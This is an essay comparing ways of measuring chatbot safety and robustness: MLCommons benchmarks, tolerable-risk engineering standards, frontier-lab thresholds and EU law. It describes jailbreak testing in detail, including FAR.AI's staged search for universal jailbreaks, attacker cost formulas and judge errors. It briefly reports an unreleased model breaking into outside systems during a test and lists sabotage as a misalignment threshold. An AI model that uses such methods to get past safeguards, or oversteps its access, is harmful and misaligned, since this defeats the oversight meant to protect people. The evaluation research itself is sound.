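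The ranking of models can also change with the language. In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma got "Good" and Mistral Large with moderation got "Very Good", the reverse of their English grades. The grades alone don't show whether Gemma broke the standard more often in French or the reference broke it less often.

Buyers don't see results for every competitor either. The French results list three systems, including a version of xAI's Grok-3, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

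MLCommons also acknowledges that the benchmark's prompts are artificial and that the test leaves out hazards such as bias. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error on a result can span more than one grade, mainly because of mistakes by the judge. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refused everything could do well. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons accepts that such a system is possible but considers it an outlier. According to the French results page, the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe.

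### A chatbot compared with itself

Neither of AILuminate's two kinds of user is an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted an attack to a particular system would get a substantially higher violation rate. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get round a system's safeguards. It is described by Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, and its main measure compares each system with itself:

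Resilience Gap = share of non-violating responses on ordinary prompts − share of non-violating responses under attack

In MLCommons' example, a system that gives non-violating responses 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. Since the system is compared with itself, the gap doesn't change when competitors improve.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 unnamed open-weight systems. They sent each system 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts, then versions of the same prompts altered by publicly known attacks. The same judge model labelled both sets of responses. On average, the share of non-violating responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so violations roughly doubled. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade, and six of those fell by two grades.

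A small gap can go with poor performance, as the results for separate hazards show:

| Hazard | Non-violating, ordinary prompts | Non-violating, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| All 12 hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, but it also had the most violations, both before and under attack. Hate had the largest gap, but fewer violations than average under attack. A system that already has many violations before an attack has less room to get worse, so the gap is only informative alongside the violation rates before and under attack.

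The gap also depends on the choice of attacks. Each attack counts equally, and at least one had almost no effect, so adding more weak attacks would shrink the average gap without making any system more robust.

Some of the gap may come from the judge. In a test on attack prompts, it missed 17.1% of violations and flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on ordinary prompts, where the average violation rate was only 20.1%, because a false alarm rate of 29.7% would have given even a flawless system a violation rate of 29.7%. If the judge raises more false alarms when a prompt contains an attack, the attacks will seem more effective than they are. Goel and colleagues used the same judge throughout to make the two rates comparable, but its error rates can differ between kinds of material. They say its accuracy is below what they would accept in a finished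 benchmark.

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a draft from October 2025. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in February it instead published version 0.7, a method for classifying attacks. Version 0.7 keeps the paired testing, but MLCommons (2026) describes it as "not a Benchmark release". In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

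### The best of a dangerous group

A chatbot can be safer than its whole reference group and still be dangerous. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, for example, sets the boundaries between grades at violation rates of 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A chatbot could therefore break the standard in one response out of 13 and still be graded "Very Good", or in almost one out of four and still be graded "Good".

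AILuminate's method also guarantees the two best small models at least a "Good", however often they break the standard, because the reference rate is the higher of their two rates. Ghosh and colleagues present this as intended.

MLCommons explains on its English results page that a good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than the reference's, within the scope of the test, "not that it is risk free". This is reasonable as long as people use the grades only to compare systems.

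MLCommons's page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" both as a "competitive" level of safety and as the "minimum acceptable level", given the state of the art. Comparing a system with others can show that it is competitive, but not that it is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm it does, which the reference rate doesn't measure.

Ghosh and colleagues also want the overall grade to help non-experts with yes-or-no questions, including "Should I buy this system?" and "Should I release this system?" A comparison is a good guide for a buyer who has already decided to buy one of the candidates. But a developer can also choose not to release a system, and a system can do better than two small open models without being safe enough to release.

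If people can already download the reference models, releasing a safer chatbot may add little danger of deliberate misuse, because anyone who wants a harmful answer can get it more easily from those models. This is a reason to build the reference group from freely available models. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that is much more capable than the reference models, because each of its violations may do more damage. It also doesn't cover vulnerable people who would never have installed an open model themselves.

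The objection doesn't apply to "Excellent", because its cut-off doesn't depend on other systems. However, Ghosh and colleagues chose that cut-off, 0.1%, as an ideal that current systems don't reach, to encourage progress. They don't derive it from an estimate of how much harm would remain at that rate or a view of how much would be acceptable.

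## Safe as risk below an agreed limit

Engineers who design railway signals or chemical plants call a system safe if the remaining risk is tolerable. They start by asking how much harm would remain and how much would be acceptable, two questions that aren't answered by AILuminate's 0.1%. Because they set the limit by deciding how much harm to accept, it doesn't depend on whether the scale has an endpoint or on how other systems perform.

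ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), written by two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. According to the guide, the strict view that "safe" means protected from all hazards is a misunderstanding, since every product carries some risk.

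Some regulators have put numbers on tolerable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry should not normally expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

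### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, turns a tolerable risk into a limit on failures. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the tank will explode unless a shut-off system works. If the people responsible agree to tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the shut-off system may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%. The standard sorts these limits into four safety integrity levels, and 0.2% falls in level 2.

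| Level | Systems needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Systems in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The standard needs two columns because the risk from a given failure rate depends on how often the system is used. A shut-off valve that fails 1% of the time may cause one accident in a century because it is rarely needed, while car brakes with the same failure rate would cause one within a single commute because drivers use them many times per trip.

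### A billion uses

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for AI systems:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Even a failure rate of 0.01% produces 100,000 failures over a billion uses. Popular chatbots reach that many uses quickly. In July 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

Evaluators can't simply put a benchmark's violation rate into this formula, because benchmarks like AILuminate measure violations on harmful requests and most real requests are harmless. Many violations also lead to nothing, for example because the user was only curious. A fairer calculation needs two more numbers. All the figures here are invented:

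| Step | Assumption | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 1 in 1,000 uses | 1,000,000 |
| Violations | Violation rate of 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Harmful incidents | 1 in 100 violations | 10 |

If people decide to tolerate ten such incidents a year, the cut-off for this chatbot is 0.1%. AILuminate's cut-off for "Excellent" is also 0.1%, but here the figure follows from the number of incidents people will tolerate. It therefore depends on how much the chatbot is used. If use grows tenfold, the cut-off falls to 0.01%, and a chatbot that was safe last year may not be safe now, even though it answers every request as before.

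The second and fourth assumptions are uncertain. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right cut-off could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. Every chatbot on AILuminate's list might pass with a cut-off of 10% and fail with one of 0.001%.

The formula also treats failures as random. But someone who finds a request that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can repeat it or post it online, so one weakness can lead to thousands of violations. Conventional software has a similar problem because a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For this reason, IEC 61508 calls for stricter software development and testing methods at higher levels instead of an estimated failure rate.

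Averages are a poor guide to catastrophes too. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10 million people has the same expected death toll as a product that kills ten people every year, but few people would regulate the two the same way. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is much stricter about large accidents. It allows one accident in 100,000 years that kills at least 10 people, but only one in 10 million years that kills at least 100, which is a hundred times less often.

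### Where AI developers draw their lines

The companies that make the most capable models have concentrated on catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. There is no record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the companies mostly define their limits by what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found such capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

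OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches this level. "Critical" covers abilities that pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

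Anthropic published its thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models against these thresholds. The table compares the two companies' main thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | None |
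| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the technical work without people | None |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or speed up AI progress dramatically for several months | A generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
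| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | None |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Only rough guides, such as "hundreds" of experts |
| Anthropic, misalignment | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | None |
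| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all its researchers and research engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the rate of progress |

Most of these thresholds are stated in words, not numbers. The clearest numbers are for AI research, where companies can at least try to measure speed and cost, but even there Anthropic and OpenAI set different limits. Allowing for their different baselines, AI that tripled the pace of progress would exceed Anthropic's limit but not reach OpenAI's.

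Anthropic's "double" means fitting two years of AI progress into one. Its policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by a factor of 3, for a combined gain of 9. Because gains multiply, doubling that rate produces a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, not 18. The doubling counts only if it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, so applying the numerical threshold still requires a qualitative judgement.

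The companies also differ over how bad an outcome has to be. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses descriptions such as "existential threats" instead of figures, and the company deals with legal definitions in separate documents. None of the capability thresholds in the table includes a maximum probability of these outcomes. They limit capability, which is only one part of risk, and each company judges whether its safeguards make the remaining risk tolerable.

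### How a test result became "Critical"

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework labels a model "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out abilities at this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited several days of internal tests and expert assessments. This standard is cautious because OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra had crossed the line, only that it lacked good evidence that Astra hadn't. Tests can become too easy to provide such evidence. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold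 After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical by early September. Zero-days are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about.

Such a rating takes a lot of judgement. Suppose, for example, that an outside tester builds a simulated company network, and a model breaks into it in every run, cheaply and without human help.

If the network was well defended and the model had to find unknown flaws to get in, the result would closely match part of OpenAI's wording. But it would come from a single simulated network rather than many real ones, and perhaps one where no human defenders were resisting the attack. To apply the label based on this result, someone would have to judge that the model would also succeed against real systems. Consistent success would make that judgement more reasonable, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many successes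 are enough.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by capability, so "Critical" describes what a model can do, not how much harm OpenAI's products are likely to cause. A Critical model with strong safeguards could pose less risk than a weaker model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

### "Appropriate" robustness in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk almost exactly as ISO and IEC do. For high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but doesn't set a percentage. Providers must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a tool that reads X-rays may need a different level from one that sorts job applications. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

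This is the engineers' view of safety without a numerical limit. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, which could help to set one. The mention of the state of the art also makes the requirement depend partly on how other systems perform, because a level that is appropriate today may not be once better methods are common.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a risk to society as a whole, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Regulators can check this figure without testing the model, but it is only loosely related to harm.

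*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a more direct method. The study is by an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and doesn't represent either body's position. Vanschoren argues that high capability isn't the same as high risk, and that a moderately capable model can still be unusually willing to help with an attack. The proposal therefore has two triggers, one based on capability benchmarks and one on safety benchmarks. Companion studies cover capability in more detail, as well as reach, which is how widely people use a model. These three measures correspond roughly to the parts of the harm formula. Capability affects how bad a failure could be, safety benchmarks estimate how often failures happen, and reach gives the number of uses.

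Because safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren suggests two stages:

1. Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap capability tests, plus tests for manipulation and loss of human control.
2. Models above a capability threshold, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, take detailed safety tests on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons.

The stages save money but weaken the second trigger. A moderately capable model that would help with weapons could fall below the capability threshold, show no sign of manipulation, and never be given the tests that would reveal the problem. Vanschoren accepts that weaker models will usually be exempt, reasoning that they are less able to cause widespread harm. That may be right for most of them, but exempting them undercuts part of the study's own case for testing safety separately.

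Vanschoren leaves the threshold's value to a group of experts from several disciplines, who would revise it as AI and the benchmarks improve. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lets the companies choose. According to METR, it requires them to define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has such levels for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for deciding whether to accept the risk.

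### Who agrees to the limit

ISO and IEC tie tolerable risk to the values of society, but the most detailed AI thresholds come from the companies that sell the models, and those companies also decide whether a model has crossed them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have had no part in agreeing to the thresholds or to how companies apply them.

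Vague wording gives the companies more discretion. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Words for probability are no clearer unless someone defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a chance of 10% or less, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Anthropic also rates its overall risks in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can see that the estimate rose, but not by how much. Anthropic also calls the alignment risk "low" in one copy of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and "very low" in an otherwise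 identical sentence in another copy.

Companies can also rewrite their limits. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The February version made the biggest change. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now recommends the full set of measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them all on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

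That argument may be correct, but it changes what the limit means. A developer can go ahead with a model whose risk is high in absolute terms if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic promises to be open when this happens, and requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Still, such a limit is closer to grading against a reference group than to the engineers' idea of tolerable risk.

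OpenAI has also been revising its limits. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. OpenAI was changing the rules just as its models reached the top level, which looks bad. But it also paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make the rules easier to pass.

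A company that learns about a new danger ought to change its policy, just as engineers revise their standards. Some changes add oversight, such as the one in April that let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But an AI company can change its own policy, while no single manufacturer can rewrite IEC 61508 when its product is about to fail to meet it.

### Would numbers be better?

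Numerical limits can make "safe" less vague. METR notes that xAI relied on them more than most companies did. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed deployment only if a system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as weapons. Anyone with the queries can check whether a system meets this condition. But 1 in 20 could be far too many or stricter than necessary, depending on how many people ask such questions and what they can do with the answers.

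A precise number without a basis can be worse than a vague phrase. Readers can see that "meaningful help" involves judgement, whereas "below 5%" looks like the result of a calculation even if somebody guessed it. A number also gives developers a target, and they can train a model until it scores 4.9% on the test even though the danger outside the test may hardly change. Microsoft also defends its verbal thresholds, in a passage that METR quotes, because they are more flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

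The weakness of the evidence behind some risk assessments supports this caution. METR (2026) originally found that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk, and that its survey results were weak evidence. Turning those results into a probability of catastrophe would have made them look stronger than they were.

Although this is a good reason not to invent probabilities, it doesn't justify letting developers interpret their own words. Courts regularly apply vague terms like "reasonable care", and the terms work tolerably well because the defendant doesn't decide what they mean.

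Outside reviewers have started to fill a small part of that role for AI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. For the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

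METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR can publish that disagreement, but under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic still determines whether a model has crossed the threshold.

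## Robustness and safety on scales without a maximum

American testers rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack. A TL-15 safe has held out for 15 minutes against skilled people with ordinary tools, and a TL-30 safe has held out for 30. Nobody expects a safe to be 100% burglar-proof, but a jeweller wants one that takes longer to open than the police take to arrive. The scale has no maximum, because somebody could always build a safe that takes longer to open.

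Some AI evaluators want to measure robustness on a scale with no maximum. They object to percentages, which stop at 100, because they think a system can always become harder to break. On this view, calling a system safe or robust means placing it on that scale.

### Robust to what?

A system is normally robust to something in particular. A chatbot, for example, can be robust to spelling mistakes but not to people who are trying to trick it. Whether the scale has a maximum depends on which disturbances are included. If a test contains 18 attacks, a system that withstands them all scores 100%, and it makes sense to call it completely robust to those 18. But if the list includes everything an attacker might ever try, it has no end, so no system can have withstood all of it. "Completely robust" then starts to sound odd in the same way as "completely tall", because neither scale has a maximum.

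A defence that scores almost perfectly against a fixed list of attacks may fail often once new attacks are added. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) cites an earlier study of 12 defences whose developers had reported failure rates near zero. Attacks designed to counter each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Safety, unlike robustness, has a natural maximum, which is zero danger. But an evaluator can still use a safety scale with no maximum. For example, the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 stop at level 4 by convention, and a committee could keep adding higher levels without ever reaching zero failures.

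Percentages also can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a test of four open models. Without an attack, none gave a harmful response, so all four had an attack success rate of 0%. With 18 attacks, three of the four reached 100%. Those three still differed on a finer score, which reflects how likely harmful text was even when the model's first choice was to refuse. A Mistral model scored 0.78 and two Qwen models scored about 0.91, where higher means more susceptible. Without an attack, the Mistral model had the worst score of the four. Since the finer score is itself built from probabilities, this result supports finer measurement as much as it supports open scales.

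A better argument for open scales is that percentages don't show how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

An evaluator can turn a failure rate into a rough measure of effort by dividing 1 by the rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, still reported percentages in November 2026. It listed the chance of breaking a model's chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to break the first model's safeguards and 18 to break the second's.

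This conversion changes which differences look large, though it adds no information. Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% doubles the average number of attempts per failure, and so does cutting it from 0.02% to 0.01%, although the first cut is a hundred times larger in percentage points. For accidents in ordinary use, the percentage points matter more because they determine how many people get hurt. For deliberate attacks, the doubling may matter more because an attacker must decide whether to keep trying. Open scales are therefore better suited to measuring robustness against attackers than safety in general.

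### The price of breaking a model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures robustness in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group tested four leading models in July 2026. It used 1,500 attacks built from publicly known techniques and a few of its own. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

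The researchers were looking for what they call universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on many requests. To count, an attack had to work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, so an attack needed 54 successes. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

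1. Try each attack on 8 requests per domain, and keep it for the domains where it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Run what is left on all 72 requests, with the 75% cut-off.

| Model | Random attacks that qualified (of 1,000) | Average cost of finding one | Expert attacks that qualified (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
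| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above about $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above about $14,200 | 0 |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money FAR.AI spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, not 63, and some of the 63 may be slight variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a budget-conscious attacker would spend before finding the first one:

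cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt is based on what the developer charges to use the model. The number of candidates depends on how common working attacks are, and the researchers raise it when the working attacks resemble one another. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests them. FAR.AI calculates that it takes 103 attempts to be reasonably confident that a candidate clears the 75% cut-off, but a careful attacker first tries each candidate 8 times and drops the obvious failures.

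Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents, 1 candidate in 50 works, and a tenth of candidates survive a quick check of 8 attempts and get 95 more. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so finding one that works costs an average of $0.02 × 50 × 17.5 = $17.50. Without the quick check, the attacker would try every candidate 103 times, and the cost would be $103.

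FAR.AI's own estimates show the same effect:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with quick check | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

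Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in every domain where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, with or without the quick check. The order of the models also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the other assumptions. The order of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains. This is possibly because many of the working cyber attacks were similar, which the formula adjusts for and the average doesn't.

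Another odd feature of the formula is that the estimated cost falls if FAR.AI raises the 75% cut-off, so that an attack has to work more often to count. An attacker needs fewer attempts to confirm that a candidate clears a 90% cut-off than a 75% one, and in the formula this reduction in attempts outweighs the greater difficulty of finding such an attack. It would be strange if a more reliable jailbreak were cheaper to find, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models under one set of assumptions than for predicting what anyone will spend.

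### Where the $14,200 comes from

The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for either model, so it could not calculate a cost per jailbreak.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent tries, you can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 candidates on average, and FAR.AI converts that number into dollars.

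The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks on the same models and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher. The bound also can't rank the models that reach it, because it is the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok on biology.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and tries again. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but cost much more to run. The true cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 could be far above $14,200, or below it for an attacker with a better method.

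FAR.AI's description of the gap between the models as "over a hundredfold" is still fair for this kind of attack. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, and the real ratio may be larger because $14,200 is a minimum.

### What the judge misses

The cost of finding a jailbreak depends on which responses count as jailbreaks. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three.

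Team members then labelled 600 responses by hand. After they rechecked the disagreements, the judge's labels matched theirs 89% of the time. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the non-jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks.

Because the judge missed nearly a quarter of successful attacks, the 75% cut-off is much stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to pass. One that always worked would score about 76%, and one that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and fail. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fail.

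The judge's misses may be part of the reason FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology in any of the four models, but they probably aren't the whole reason. FAR.AI did find ten on Grok 4.3, an older model, so the misses are probably concentrated in some attacks and rare in others. Still, the judge's errors mostly make models look more expensive to break.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models, and the judge missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). But the hand-labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

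Two judges can disagree about which model is more robust. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on responses from two older Llama models under the same attack. People counted 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's as successes, a difference too small to tell the models apart. One automatic judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9% because it missed most of Llama 3's failures. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7% because it mistook refusals for harmful responses. If every attempt cost the same, breaking Llama 3 would cost more than twice as much as breaking Llama 2 according to the first judge, and less than half as much according to the second.

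### A standard that a model can only fail

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. Roughly, a model fails the standard if someone can readily find a combination of the listed techniques that reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

As with AILuminate, passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because FAR.AI tried 1,500 of more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques and the standard omits whole classes of attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

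FAR.AI's Minimal Standard asks only for defences that several leading developers have described publicly and already use. FAR.AI therefore doesn't have to say how much robustness is enough, and a developer that fails can't reply that the task is impossible. The standard partly compares developers with a reference group, although FAR.AI measures robustness on a scale without a maximum. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so "meets the Minimal Standard" needs a version number, as AILuminate's grades do.

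### Counting operations and hours

The dollar cost of breaking a model depends on both the strength of its safeguards and the developer's prices. If the developer halves its prices, the model becomes half as expensive to break even though the safeguards haven't changed. Attackers do save that money, so the lower figure is accurate, but it's odd to treat it as evidence of weaker safeguards.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure robustness by the computation an attack uses. They borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where it means the amount of computation needed to break a code. For each attack, they add up the arithmetic operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. They then plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used per request. One summary of the curve is the computation at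 which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

If an attack doesn't succeed on at least half the requests within the ten queries allowed, its cost is recorded as infinite. Like FAR.AI's bound, the infinite value comes from where the test stopped. One version of the model Tulu 3 had an infinite cost under two attacks, although one succeeded on 31% of the requests and the other on 42%.

The results also show how much a model's robustness can depend on what it is tested against. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had extra safety training. Computation is in trillions of operations.

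| Attack | Ordinary: computation to break half | Safety-trained: computation to break half | Ordinary: broken after ten queries | Safety-trained: broken after ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | Never reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
| Middle | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Cheapest | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

The extra training made the model more robust to two of the attacks and less robust to the third. An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacks matter before placing the two versions on a single robustness scale. A sensible attacker would choose the working attack that takes the least effort, and by that measure the safety-trained version is slightly more robust.

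The computation an attack requires, like its price, can rise without any gain in robustness, because larger models take more arithmetic to run. For the attack that used the most computation, succeeding on half the requests took 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as against the smallest. The largest model is also about 15 times the size, so much of the increase probably comes from running a larger model. The rest may be real resistance, since the attack success rate fell from 99% to 73%. For the attack that used the least computation, the largest model required only 2.8 times as much as the smallest, and the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

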